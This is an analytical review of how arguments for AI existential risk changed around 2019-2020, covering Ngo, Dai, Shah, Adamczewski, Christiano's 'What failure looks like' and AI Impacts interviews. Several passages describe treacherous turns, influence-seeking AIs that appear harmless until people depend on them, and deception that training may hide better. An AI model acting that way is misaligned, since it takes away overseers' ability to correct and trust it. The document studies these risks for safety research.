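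Shah's summary also shows how easily the categories shift. Ngo's fourth argument is about whether people's values stay acceptable over enormous lengths of time, but Shah describes it as saying that a good future requires us to solve hard philosophical problems that humans can't yet solve. That is closer to what Dai calls the argument from philosophical difficulty, and Dai had complained in the comments that Ngo had left that argument out.

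Dai had originally seen three ways for AI to get philosophy right. People could solve all the important problems in advance and program in the answers. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Or an AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans. Others had since suggested two more. The world could stop developing new technology for thousands or millions of years while people think, or AIs could protect users who care about philosophy until those users have worked it out. These suggestions made Dai slightly more optimistic, but he thought competition, poor coordination and human weakness would make it hard to carry out any of the five without something going wrong.

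### Four changes in the field

Ngo took the number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. Like Garfinkel, he saw justification drift as a warning sign. But he mainly concluded that the AI safety community was still confused about the problem it faced. He asked researchers to publish more of their basic reasoning, including descriptions of how people would deploy AGI and what would then go wrong.

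Dai thought the warning was unfair to the field's founders. He said many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from early on, though perhaps nobody had written them up as clearly or stressed them as much. One of his examples was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It already assumed that people's present values aren't safe to build on. Dai also recalled that people wanted to create a singleton, a single dominant system, partly because they feared that competition among many AIs would make a bad outcome unavoidable. So at least some early writers already had something like the prosaic alignment problem in mind.

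Ngo apologised and explained that he was trying to describe the field as a whole. He then named four changes over the past decade:

1. People were much more concerned about target loading and inner optimisers.
2. They talked less about recursive self-improvement as a key reason why AI would be dangerous and more about what happens when hardware scales up. He also thought that a larger share of safety researchers now expected a slow takeoff.
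3. They considered prosaic alignment both more important and more tractable.
4. They had seriously criticised the idea that rationality alone would make an AGI pursue long-term goals insatiably.

Ngo suggested three possible explanations for the shifts. First, newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, disagreed with them and come up with others. Second, the original proponents might have changed their minds. Third, people might have misread the early writers, or the early writers might have overemphasised some of their beliefs, in which case only the emphasis had changed. Ngo said he would be rather surprised if any one of these explained most of the shifts.

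Another commenter thought the shift was mostly one of emphasis, because the successes of narrow AI had made it easier to believe that engineers could build a superintelligence directly, one component at a time. If taking over the world requires 5 cognitive modules, people can build all of them, but if it requires 500, they probably have to build an AI that builds the rest. On this account, people stopped talking about self-improvement because the argument no longer depended on it, and they could be just as worried as before.

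Dai is a better witness to the shift than Ngo, who was new to the field and said he had a very limited view of how it had evolved. Ngo had also linked to Garfinkel's talk in his post, so he and Garfinkel aren't fully independent observers. Dai had been in the field since the early days and was arguing against Ngo, yet he agreed that the four changes were real and that a change of emphasis didn't entirely explain them.

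Shah's review a year later gives some support to the second and fourth changes. It covers several articles that tried to repair the argument about utility functions after people criticised it. Shah reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. On takeoff, he found two posts that argued forcefully for continuous progress and no compelling response to either. He warned that this didn't mean researchers agreed, and guessed that people at MIRI had unpublished arguments for a jump.

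### Twenty-six sources of risk

Two months after Ngo's post, Dai made his own list. He complained that AI risk had so many causes that it was getting hard to keep them all in mind. He wanted a list complete enough that if none of its items happened, we would have mostly eliminated the existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell. He spent a couple of hours writing down 26 items and asked readers what he had missed. The list is now the joint work of Dai and Kokotajlo (2019), *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, but Dai wrote the original alone.

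Dai didn't group his items. One way to do so is by what goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | Dai's original items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People have too little time or control | Too little time or effort for safety; too little global coordination; computing power that is too cheap | 3 |
| An AI gets the wrong goal or loses the right one | Misspecified or mislearned goals; inner optimisers; influence-seeking; design or coding errors; unfamiliar conditions; drift as an AI modifies itself | 6 |
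| Designers make a philosophical error | Errors about ethics, about philosophical method, about priors or decision theory, and about acausal reasoning; fixing today's values too early | 5 |
| People in control of AIs have or acquire bad values | AIs that get wrong values from the people who control them; ethical disasters before people are morally mature; deliberate corruption of human values; accidental corruption | 4 |
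| Safe AIs and humans can't compete | A treacherous turn or loss of property rights; gradual loss of influence; a competitive advantage for goal-directed AIs; competitive AIs that are too hard to align or use safely | 4 |
| AI speeds up the wrong things | Progress towards goals that are easy to measure; risky technology that outpaces wisdom | 2 |
| AIs cause vast harm through simulation or threats | Mind crime; extortion between AIs | 2 |

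Acausal reasoning is about agents that an AI can't causally affect, but whose choices may depend on their predictions of what the AI will do. Mind crime would happen if an AI simulated people, or other beings that matter morally, in so much detail that the simulations suffered.

Only six of the 26 items are about an AI that has the wrong goal, which is the main way things go wrong in the classic argument. The intelligence explosion doesn't have its own item. Dai mentions it in brackets in the first item, along with a race between developers, as an example of why there might be too little time for safety work. Other parts of the classic argument also appear within broader items. Self-modification is listed as a cause of value drift, and the treacherous turn shares an item with the loss of property rights, as something that might happen if humans and their AIs can't compete. None of the items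 includes the claim that one system will pull far ahead of all the others.

This may not mean much, because Dai mostly gave a source its own number if he thought it needed more attention, and his readers hardly needed a reminder about the intelligence explosion. The list is better evidence of how much else worried him. Two months earlier he had said that the other arguments had been there from the start, and here he listed many of them at the same level as the intelligence explosion.

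Dai wrote that he wanted to re-emphasise the "disjunctive" nature of AI risk. A disjunctive case needs only one of several things to be true, whereas a conjunctive case needs every step to be true. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, by Sotala, argues that things could go wrong in several ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. Sotala mostly looks for alternatives within the story of an AI that turns against people, such as different levels of strategic advantage, routes to dangerous capability, ways for an AI to gain autonomy and numbers of AIs. This approach can keep the general shape of the classic argument, but many of Dai's items are disasters in which no AI turns on anyone.

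Dai admitted that his list wasn't fully disjunctive, because some items are causes or subcategories of others. For example, poor coordination matters because it leaves too little time for safety, and influence-seeking behaviour may just be a combination of mislearned goals and inner optimisers. Cheap computing power is on the list because it could lead to one or more of the others. Dai thought it might eventually make sense to turn the list into a graph, with arrows showing which items lead to which.

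The overlap affects how worrying a long list should be. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 26 items has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{26}$, or about 41%, if the items are independent, but only 2% if they all describe the same event. Without the graph, we can infer very little about the total risk from the number of items.

Overlap can also make the risk easier to reduce. A commenter suggested looking for simple ideas that address several items at once. For example, an AI could check every piece of code before running it, to see whether running it would do harm by the AI's own values. This might prevent both inner optimisers and mind crime, and perhaps problems nobody has thought of yet. The commenter compared fixing each item separately to fitting a statistical model too closely to its data. Someone else replied that a thorough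 check might have to do much of what the code does, and so might be just as harmful.

The list grew mainly through readers' suggestions. In June 2019 Dai added four items, two of them from William Saunders and one from Michael Cohen. Cohen asked people to imagine an indestructible box with a screen showing the true amount of good in the world. He said we still wouldn't know how to build an agent that raises the number by doing good, because the agent might take over the world and tamper with the camera that reads the screen. He thought this might be the most fundamental source of AI risk, and Dai's original list had no separate item for it.

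Daniel Kokotajlo told Dai that the list was worth keeping up to date and that he would do it himself someday if Dai didn't. Dai then had the site's administrators make Kokotajlo a co-author so that he could edit it. In February 2020 Kokotajlo added commitment races, in which each AI hurries to commit to a position before the others do and so commits to something disastrous. Two more additions that year brought the list to 33 items, and another two in August 2021 brought it to 35. But Kokotajlo never produced the encyclopedic account he had imagined, and he later admitted that becoming a co-author had not motivated him.

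How long such a list should be depends partly on what "AI risk" means, which Dai and Shah argued about online in January 2020. Shah expected most people to understand it as accidental harm from an AI that optimises for goals we don't share. Dai used it for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, and pointed out that Luke Muehlhauser had defined it as "the risk of AI-caused extinction". Another participant preferred the narrow meaning because it helps outsiders see that the problems are concrete and technical, and because a term that covers everything soon becomes a buzzword. Dai answered that there was no clear line between technical and philosophical problems. For example, he asked whether defining the right goal for an AI that governs the world is a technical problem or a philosophical one. The other participant was mostly convinced, mainly by the history of the term.

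On the narrow meaning of "AI risk", human safety and most misuse aren't arguments for it, so a list that includes them may reflect only a broader use of the term, not a shift in the arguments.

### Shah's review of the literature

Ngo started from conversations and Dai from memory, while Shah started from published work. His *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* came out in January 2020 and covers public work on alignment from 2019 and some from 2018. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300, most of which his newsletter had already summarised. He tried to explain each one in a way its author would accept and put his own opinions in italics. He also left out the names of authors and organisations, and suggested that this might help readers judge the ideas without relying on their trust in the source.

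This makes the review the most systematic of the three inventories, but it covers only what people wrote. An argument that many people believed but nobody wrote about in those two years would be missing, while one that provoked a long exchange of posts takes up a lot of room. Shah also skipped areas he hadn't followed, and he ordered the topics by how they connect, not by importance. The review is also not independent of the other two inventories, since its section on arguments for AI risk opens with links to posts that list such arguments, including Dai's.

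Shah starts with the classic argument, in a part on what he calls the foundational writing. He contrasts it with Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, which has many specialised systems. Critics of this model say that a single system trained end to end will eventually do better than a collection of parts. One reply is that people once made a similar prediction about capitalism, that firms would grow too large, and it didn't come true. Shah notes that the model makes the traditional risks less likely but doesn't make AI safe, and that it may make other risks greater.

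The separate section on arguments for risk mostly covers newer material. The argument that people had discussed a lot was that AGI might lock in philosophical ideas, so people must get their philosophy right first. Shah's example is population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Impossibility results in that field suggest that any utility function will have some implication people find hard to accept, so it might be a mistake to give an AI any fixed utility function. Shah then mentions AIs that outcompete humans economically, give us technologies we aren't ready for or amplify human weaknesses.

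Shah also describes two scenarios proposed for a world without a sudden jump. In one, AI makes society much better at improving whatever is easy to measure, which isn't what people care about. In the other, developers accidentally train AIs to seek influence, and the AIs behave well until they are capable enough to fail catastrophically. Dai had included both in his list. Shah reports the criticism that such problems cause only limited losses, and says several people disagreed with it.

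Shah also has a section on arguments against risk. It covers Garfinkel's talk, a post collecting general reasons to be sceptical of predictions of AI risk, another on why complex and fragile human values might not make a catastrophe likely, and the AI Impacts interviews with people who expected AI to go well by default. In his short summary of the review, he calls the reasons for optimism disjunctive as well. There may be no problem. If there is one, machine learning researchers may solve it after "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger, or the world may coordinate not to build unaligned AI.

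So Shah describes the hopeful case with the same word that Dai uses for the worrying one. The two cases are compatible, because each source of risk leads to catastrophe only if nothing stops it in time. But the remedies don't work equally well against everything on Dai's list. A household robot that did something alarming would be a warning shot. People who gradually lose influence to AIs over decades might never see a failure alarming enough to warn them, and an early mistake about ethics might look like success to the people who made it.

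### The three-step argument

After these sections, Shah writes that despite the apparent controversy, the AI safety community generally agrees on a broader argument for working on AI safety. It has three steps:

1. Superhuman agents are not required to treat humans well, just as humans aren't required to treat gorillas well.
2. We should have a good technical reason to expect that superhuman agents will treat humans well.
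3. We don't currently have such a reason.

Shah's argument starts from the same place as Ngo's second species argument but reaches a more modest conclusion. Ngo argues that we should expect more intelligent entities to end up in control, while Shah argues only that nobody has shown they will treat us well, and that somebody should show this. Shah's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump in capabilities, a single dominant system or a theorem about rational agents, so someone who rejects all of *Superintelligence* can still accept it.

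Many people can agree on the argument partly because accepting it commits them to little. It doesn't include a probability of catastrophe, so Garfinkel could accept every step despite his low estimate, and so could someone who expected AI to kill everyone. It also doesn't cover what kind of work would help or how soon anyone needs to do it.

Each step can be disputed. The first compares people to gorillas, but gorillas didn't design humans, whereas people will design AI systems and can test them. It also assumes that there will be superhuman *agents*, which Drexler's model puts in doubt. The third was Shah's judgement of the state of research in January 2020, and new results could change it.

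Sceptics have the strongest grounds to question the second step, because it requires a *technical* reason. Garfinkel expected developers to notice a bad goal largely for commercial reasons, since nobody can sell a cleaning robot that rips open cushions. If such reasons are enough, people can be fairly confident in AI before anyone has a theory of alignment. They aren't enough if a system can hide its goal from its developers until they can no longer correct it.

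Shah offered no survey to support his claim of general agreement. He had read and summarised the field's output for his newsletter, so he was well placed to judge what its writers accepted, but less well placed to speak for researchers who didn't write posts.

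## A dependency analysis of one book: Adamczewski, 2019

Tom Adamczewski chose a narrower subject than Ngo, Dai or Shah. He took the one argument that *Superintelligence* makes in detail and asked which of its assumptions the conclusion needs. He then sorted the newer arguments by which of those assumptions they don't rely on.

Adamczewski wrote his essay in February 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. He published it on 25 May, "despite significant flaws", because he was starting a new job and didn't expect to have time to revise it. He said that many of the ideas were originally Garfinkel's, and he thanked Ngo, Shah and Drexler, among others, for help with earlier versions. So agreement between him and Garfinkel is closer to one opinion than to two. This overlap matters less than it would in a report of what researchers believe, because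 readers can check his reasoning.

Some of them did so online after Ngo posted a summary. One reader, who had written many comments on Ngo's own list, was reluctant to join in. This reader suspected that people had already discussed the draft at length in private, and wondered why some of its questions were still open when they seemed to have fairly obvious answers.

### What the jump does in the argument

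Adamczewski finds three features in Bostrom's argument: the alignment problem is the source of the risk; superintelligent AI is likely to come from a discontinuous jump in one system's capabilities; and an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, is a likely outcome. He argues that Bostrom needs the jump to conclude that such a catastrophe is likely, because three steps in the argument depend on it.

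The jump matters first to the argument that an AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage. To take over the world, a system has to be stronger than people and far stronger than every other AI system. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives a reason to think that gradual progress would prevent this. A slightly worse version of something is easier to work out how to build, so somebody will have a slightly worse AI first. That AI would already bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so a superintelligence would face rivals that were nearly as well armed.

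The jump also rules out trial and error. In a passage that one of his readers quotes, Adamczewski says that in a continuous scenario AI stays at each level of capability long enough for people to gain experience with it, see small accidents and fix any misalignment. He says a moderate discontinuity could lead to accidents that kill thousands of people, but he thinks only a very strong one could produce a single moment in which AI causes an existential catastrophe.

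The treacherous turn is the last step that depends on the jump. If progress is gradual, AIs should first produce the clumsy deceptions that Garfinkel expected. *Continuity Assumptions*, a later post, describes an AI at this stage as being on the border of generality, with some deceptive tendencies but little skill at deceiving. Researchers could test their ideas for alignment on such a system, and seeing its attempts to deceive people would convince more of them that the problem is real. If progress is continuous, a single training step can't turn an AI that is bad at deception into one that kills everybody.

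### Arguments that drop a feature

Ngo noted in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that most of the arguments on his list came from the classic argument or built on it. Adamczewski describes this relationship more precisely by asking which of the three features each newer argument keeps.

Adamczewski credits Christiano and Katja Grace with a family of arguments that still involve the alignment problem but don't depend on a jump. In these arguments, people need to solve alignment before advanced AIs are at work throughout the economy, or those AIs will gradually cause human values to fade from prominence. Shah, who drafted a summary of Adamczewski's essay for his own newsletter, explained that a gradual loss of control depends on the difference in capability between AIs and humans. That difference can become enormous even if no AI is ever far enough ahead of the next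 most capable one to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Adamczewski complained that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones. This had become less true by the time he published, because Christiano had posted *What failure looks like* in March 2019. Christiano thought AI catastrophe probably wouldn't look like the stereotype, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and he described two other ways things could go wrong.

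The first begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, since it can search a huge number of strategies for one that raises the score. So companies get better at making profits, eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have an effect on the world.

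In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people at first notice these problems and choose better measures. But the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to repair directly, so people have to make repairs by trial and error too, which again requires something easy to measure. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, so even well-informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that it is.

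Christiano's other scenario in *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence. Training selects ways of behaving that score well. A system that understands the world and wants influence will also score well, because doing so is a good way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intend. One reason for reassurance is that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to help its score. But if it has still learned the goal imperfectly by then, a little more influence-seeking might improve its score as much as learning the goal better would.

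At first these systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Some fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually people depend on automated systems so heavily that they couldn't recover if many failed at once. At that point the systems gain nothing by behaving well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few to fail, which worsens the crisis and makes others fail. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also imagines a version without any visible disaster, in which generals give an order one day and find that the automated army ignores it.

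Adamczewski also discusses three risks that don't come from the alignment problem. People could misuse AI, for example to make a totalitarian regime harder to overthrow. AI could make war between great powers more likely. Competition could also cause value erosion, the gradual loss of what people care about, by rewarding those who give it up. To see how value erosion differs from misalignment, suppose one company spends part of its profits on art and parks while another reinvests everything. If AI makes competition fierce enough, only the second survives, even though both companies' AIs did exactly what their owners asked.

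| Argument | Alignment problem as the source | Discontinuity | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Kept | Kept | Likely |
| Gradual loss of control | Kept | Dropped | Left open |
| Misuse | Dropped | Not essential | Rarely on that scale |
| Great-power war | Dropped | Not essential | Rarely on that scale |
| Value erosion | Dropped | Not essential | Rarely on that scale |

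The entry "left open" reflects Adamczewski's impression that Christiano and Grace were agnostic about whether to call the harm existential. The answer seems to depend partly on how the term is defined. In the slower of Christiano's two scenarios, humanity still spreads to the stars, but by then our current values are one force among many, and not a particularly strong one. If an existential catastrophe includes permanently losing most of what the future could have been, this scenario could count as one even if nobody died.

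The boundary between misalignment and value erosion is also less clear than it looks in the table. Christiano expects reasonable people to dispute whether AIs' purposes are much worse than those shareholders would have pursued anyway. One of Adamczewski's readers worried that alignment work could itself erode values. This reader cared about individual experience and about people having different values, and feared that some of this would be lost if researchers wrote human values into a formal specification and enforced it.

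Shah had a different objection to the last three arguments. He couldn't see why they were specific to AI, since people can misuse any important technology or go to war over it. An argument for working on AI doesn't have to be unique to AI, but it should explain why someone worried about war or dictatorship would do better to work on AI than on something else. According to Shah, nobody had yet argued for any of these risks in enough detail to explain this.

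The table omits one combination, a jump without any alignment problem. A government with a perfectly obedient AI far ahead of all others would itself have a decisive strategic advantage. Misuse doesn't require a jump, but a jump could turn it from a serious harm into a permanent dictatorship over the whole world. Someone who stops expecting a jump therefore has reason to worry less about misuse too.

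### Whether a large lead needs a jump

The claim that a decisive strategic advantage requires a discontinuity is the easiest of the three to test, because part of it can be checked with arithmetic. If two projects follow the same smooth exponential curve and one is eight months ahead, the leader is $2^{8/24} \approx 1.26$ times as capable as its rival when capability doubles every 24 months, and $2^{8/4} = 4$ times as capable when it doubles every 4 months.

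Four times the capability might not be decisive. If capabilities add up, five rivals that are each a quarter as capable as the leader could together outmatch it. A thousandfold lead, which sounds more like Bostrom's scenario, would require the project to be about ten doublings ahead, or more than three years at one doubling every 4 months. So an ordinary exponential curve can concentrate power, but a short lead isn't enough for world domination unless doublings are very fast.

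A steeper curve can open a much larger gap. Take the explosive case of Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence runs to infinity at some date $T$, and suppose a rival follows the same curve with a delay of $L$. At time $t$, the leader's intelligence divided by the rival's is

$$1 + \frac{L}{T-t}$$

Eight months before $T$, a project with an eight-month lead is twice as intelligent as its rival. One month before $T$ it is 9 times as intelligent, and one week before, about 36 times. Real systems would run into physical limits before $T$. Until then the curve is smooth, so a gap this large could arise without either project making a breakthrough that the other missed.

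People living through such growth might still call it a jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal reporting some improvement on a benchmark. The year it goes from 66 to 200 is far more dramatic, though the growth rate is the same. Shah writes in his summary that a decisive advantage requires "some sort of discontinuity". That claim is close to true if a discontinuity can be a smooth curve steep enough to surprise everyone, but false if it has to be a break in the curve.

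Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the post in which he later found a flaw, came out three months after the essay. In the sped-up Industrial Revolution he imagined, an eight-month lead equals between about 7 and 67 years of industrial progress. A navy 7 years behind can still fight, but a navy 67 years behind would be like the wooden warships of 1850 facing the steel battleships of 1917.

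The comparison assumes that the lead stays at eight months while everything else speeds up. If progress becomes six times as fast and the lead also shrinks sixfold, from eight months to 40 days, the leader is still only 1.26 times as capable. So ruling out a decisive advantage requires showing that leads would shrink at least roughly in proportion as progress speeds up.

### Whether gradual progress lets people fix things

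Adamczewski's argument about trial and error has a related weakness. He says that in a continuous scenario AI stays at the same level long enough for people to learn from small accidents. This is true only if progress is also slow. If capability doubles smoothly every 4 months, it grows eightfold in a year, and a year-long investigation will end with recommendations for a system that is long out of date. He does say that slower scenarios make the problem easier, but he sorts scenarios by continuity and leaves out speed, which the time people have to react depends on.

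The reader who quoted the passage agreed that a slower takeoff would be easier but disagreed about how slow was slow enough. The reader was confident that 200 years would be, and less sure about faster takeoffs. As "just a thought", the reader described a scenario that doesn't require a jump. Accidents worsen over years or even decades, while nobody manages to solve alignment, or aligned systems are so much weaker that people can't resist working on the unsafe ones. Each accident leads to a bitter political fight about what to do. Some countries ban the research, and others speed it up on the theory that smarter systems will help with alignment. Eventually one of the accidents is an existential catastrophe.

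Shah replied that people might not be able to fix misalignment early, because they might see a problem without having an easy way to fix it. The system might also be "aligned enough" to be useful while its capability is low. This is a good answer to Garfinkel's example of the cleaning robot. A robot that cleans well and only occasionally damages a cushion might sell very well, and its maker could put off the harder problem until the next, more capable model.

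Still, Shah expected people to handle the problem if it arose. He said this was mostly because of a general faith in humanity, and that nobody had a good account of why the problem wouldn't happen or how people would fix it. His reply supports the claim that a catastrophe is possible without a jump, but it doesn't restore Bostrom's conclusion, because Adamczewski was asking what makes a catastrophe *likely*. On that narrower question, Adamczewski may well be right about the book. Without a jump, a catastrophe also requires people to fail for years to solve a problem they can see, and *Superintelligence* contains much less explanation of why they would.

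Later writers tried to supply that part. *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even in a smooth takeoff people need to solve some difficult alignment problems early and thoroughly. It compares the situation to Factorio, a computer game about automation in which the player crash-lands on a planet, wants only to go home, and has to build a rocket to get there. The author found it very hard not to take other creatures' things when those creatures moved as slowly as plants. The example depends on how much faster AIs are than people, which is Shah's point about which gap matters. However, a game designed around expansion is weak evidence about what an AI would want. Joe Carlsmith also restated the case without relying on a jump in a 2021 report.

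### A treacherous turn without a jump

*What failure looks like* is a direct test of the claim about the treacherous turn, because in it AIs turn on people without any jump in capabilities. In Christiano's second scenario, people instead become more dependent on AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that people could recover from a widespread failure as long as automated systems ran less than 40% of essential services, and that this share rises by 5 points a year. Nothing special happens to the technology in the year the share passes 40%, but from then on an influence-seeking system has a reason to stop cooperating that it didn't have before.

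Christiano accepts that there would be warnings. He expects systems to fail from time to time and people to understand the danger in general terms. But the size of the risk would be hard to judge, and reducing it might be expensive. People might not act until they saw a clear warning, and if they were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one.

Correcting the failures could also make the remaining ones harder to find. If developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. People can stop such systems only while they understand something that the systems don't. Once the systems can outthink people, people need other AIs to check them, and those AIs may seek influence too.

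This doesn't defeat the point in *Continuity Assumptions* that weak deception should come before strong deception, so researchers would still get the chance to study the weak kind. They are safer if they find out why a system deceives and change that. But if they just keep training until they no longer catch it deceiving, they may have taught it to hide its deception better, and it is hard to tell from the outside which they have done.

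Christiano's scenarios can begin without a jump, but a jump would make them worse. He calls fast takeoff a key risk factor, and says he is scared even if there are several years to respond. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

### Who relied on the jump

The number of people who relied on the jump mattered in practice. Lempel and colleagues noted in 2020 that arguments for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars in philanthropic spending and many career changes. Adamczewski asked researchers to say which arguments were crucial for them. He thought this would prevent misunderstandings with sceptics and sympathetic outsiders, and help people judge the case for prioritising AI and choose what to work on. For example, someone who expects a sudden jump should try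 to get the technical details right in advance. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the slower a takeoff people expect, the more they should work on being able to steer government and corporate policy as the new technologies arrive.

Adamczewski described three attitudes among long-termists, people who care most about the effects of their actions on the far future. Some prioritise AI because they think a jump is probable, and would reconsider if they stopped thinking so. Some have reasons that don't involve a jump. Others see a jump as the only plausible way to affect the long-term future, so they prioritise AI because a jump is possible, largely regardless of how likely it is. He added that many people probably held a mixture of these attitudes.

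One reader thought an important group was missing, namely people whose case for working on AI depends on a jump that they consider unlikely but likely enough to be worth preparing for. Unlike those who see no alternative to AI, they would switch to something else if the chance fell far enough. Suppose that work on AI does ten times as much good as work on pandemics if there is a jump, and none if there isn't. AI is then the better choice if the chance of a jump is above 10%. Someone who puts it at 20% will work on AI while thinking that a jump probably won't happen, but will switch to pandemics if their estimate falls to 5%.

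The reader had the impression that a large portion of the people motivated by the possibility of a jump already thought one unlikely, but admitted to not knowing the community well enough to say how large. If that was right, evidence that a jump is unlikely might not change many minds. It would also explain a misunderstanding the reader described, in which outsiders often assume that people who work on existential risks think them likely. The reader said that most of those people consider the risks unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention anyway.

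Another reader doubted that the old and new arguments divided so neatly over sudden growth. One early worry was whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its values, and that problem exists at any speed. The newer worry about arms races depends on people expecting sudden growth to give whoever moves first an advantage. This is a fair correction to any simple story in which the field gave up on sudden growth. But an arms race requires only that governments or companies *believe* in a sudden advantage. They could cut corners on safety to pursue an advantage that doesn't exist, so the worry about racing can still apply even if Christiano is right about how AI develops.

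The same reader suggested that the community's boundaries might have moved. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main risk was that bad people would use AI, and by 2019 more of them may have counted as members. Adamczewski's analysis can't settle this, because it compares arguments and doesn't count the people who held them.

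## Interviews and a survey of researchers

Adamczewski's comparison of arguments and Shah's review of published work don't show how researchers would answer if asked directly. To find out, AI Impacts interviewed a handful of researchers at length, and Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135.

AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* describes the 2019 interviews as part of a project on arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe by default, which roughly means safe without any special effort by long-termists. Asya Bergal and Robert Long did most of the interviewing. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, names five interviewees: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis. AI Impacts chose them as prominent researchers, inside and outside the safety field, who were relatively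 optimistic. Shah summarised all the conversations except Davis's, including his own, in his newsletter.

The interviewers didn't use a fixed questionnaire. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a transcript from August 2019, Bergal said they hadn't really planned how to talk to people. She asked Shah for a short version of his view of the argument for AI risk and where he disagreed with people who found it more convincing. Shah began with ethics, since someone who doesn't care much about the far future will care less about AI safety. Long set this aside because he and Bergal were looking for disagreements about facts. They also asked about timelines, whether current techniques could lead to AGI, and what safety work seemed promising.

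### Three estimates of 10%

Three of the interviewees gave a figure of about 10%, but each was estimating something different. Gleave estimated the chance that AI safety is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests, meaning that any design not based on mathematical principles will be unsafe.

Shah estimated the chance that AI systems will cause human extinction by working against people, if long-termists make no additional effort to prevent it. He called the number extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for what other researchers believed. His estimate leaves out war, misuse and every other way AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

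Christiano's figure was the share of the future's expected value lost to AI risk, which he thought a concerted effort could reduce to 5%. The figure isn't a probability of catastrophe, because a certain loss of a tenth of the future's value would also count as 10%.

Christiano started from the presumption that very few things can be this damaging. If 100 separate things each removed 10% of the future's value, only $0.9^{100}$ of it would be left, or about one part in 38,000. One of the newsletter's readers asked why we should assume the future has much expected value left. Another comment answered by comparing fragile worlds, which contain 100 such dangers, with robust worlds, which contain none. A robust world is then about 38,000 times as valuable, so nearly all the expected value is in robust worlds even if half of all worlds are fragile.

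This is a good reason to make plans that pay off in robust worlds, but it doesn't make it more likely that we live in one. Someone else compared it to falling from a 90-storey building, where most of the expected value is in the cases where there is a net, but you will still almost certainly die. Richard Ngo accepted Christiano's argument but wanted the summaries to make clear that it weighted possible worlds by their value.

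Hanson was optimistic for a different reason. He thought AGI was probably centuries away, because progress in most fields is gradual and earlier AI booms hadn't amounted to much. His comparison with earlier booms is much less convincing now.

Apart from Hanson, these people were optimists mainly by comparison with MIRI. Shah's 10% is at least ten times the probability Garfinkel gave in 2020 for existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, although the two were answering slightly different questions.

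### What the optimists had in common

Shah found that all four people in his summary were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. They also expected the problem to become easier to solve as people learned more about powerful AI, and expected machine learning researchers to try to solve it.

Gleave and Shah had different objections to the traditional arguments. Gleave pointed out that an AI would start with no resources or legal protections and would have to defeat all of humanity from that position. Shah doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that pursues it. He thought systems trained by reinforcement learning were more like a loose collection of rules of thumb that tend to earn reward. When Long asked why this would make AI safer, Shah said he didn't know that it would, but that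 it made him less confident in the original arguments.

Christiano thought the case for doom was plausible but had many "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that lets a character escape harm. They match the reasons for optimism in Shah's review: there may be no problem, the problem may be solved, or people may coordinate. Any one of these is enough. If there were three independent saving throws, each with an even chance of working, the chance that all of them fail would be one in eight. But they might well fail together. For example, an AI that hides its goals could make the technical problem harder and also give people less reason to coordinate.

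Shah qualified his doubts about a jump. He suspected that humans can pick up so many tasks so quickly because of a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to learn from a culture. Once AI reaches roughly human level on these abilities, it might start to beat people at many tasks at once, even if the abilities themselves had improved smoothly.

Bergal noticed that much of the optimism didn't come from technical knowledge, even though most of the interviewees were technical researchers. For example, she thought economists, sociologists or perhaps neuroscientists were better placed to judge whether AI advances through many small improvements or one big insight. She would normally have deferred to safety researchers about AGI, but their expertise gives them less authority on questions like this.

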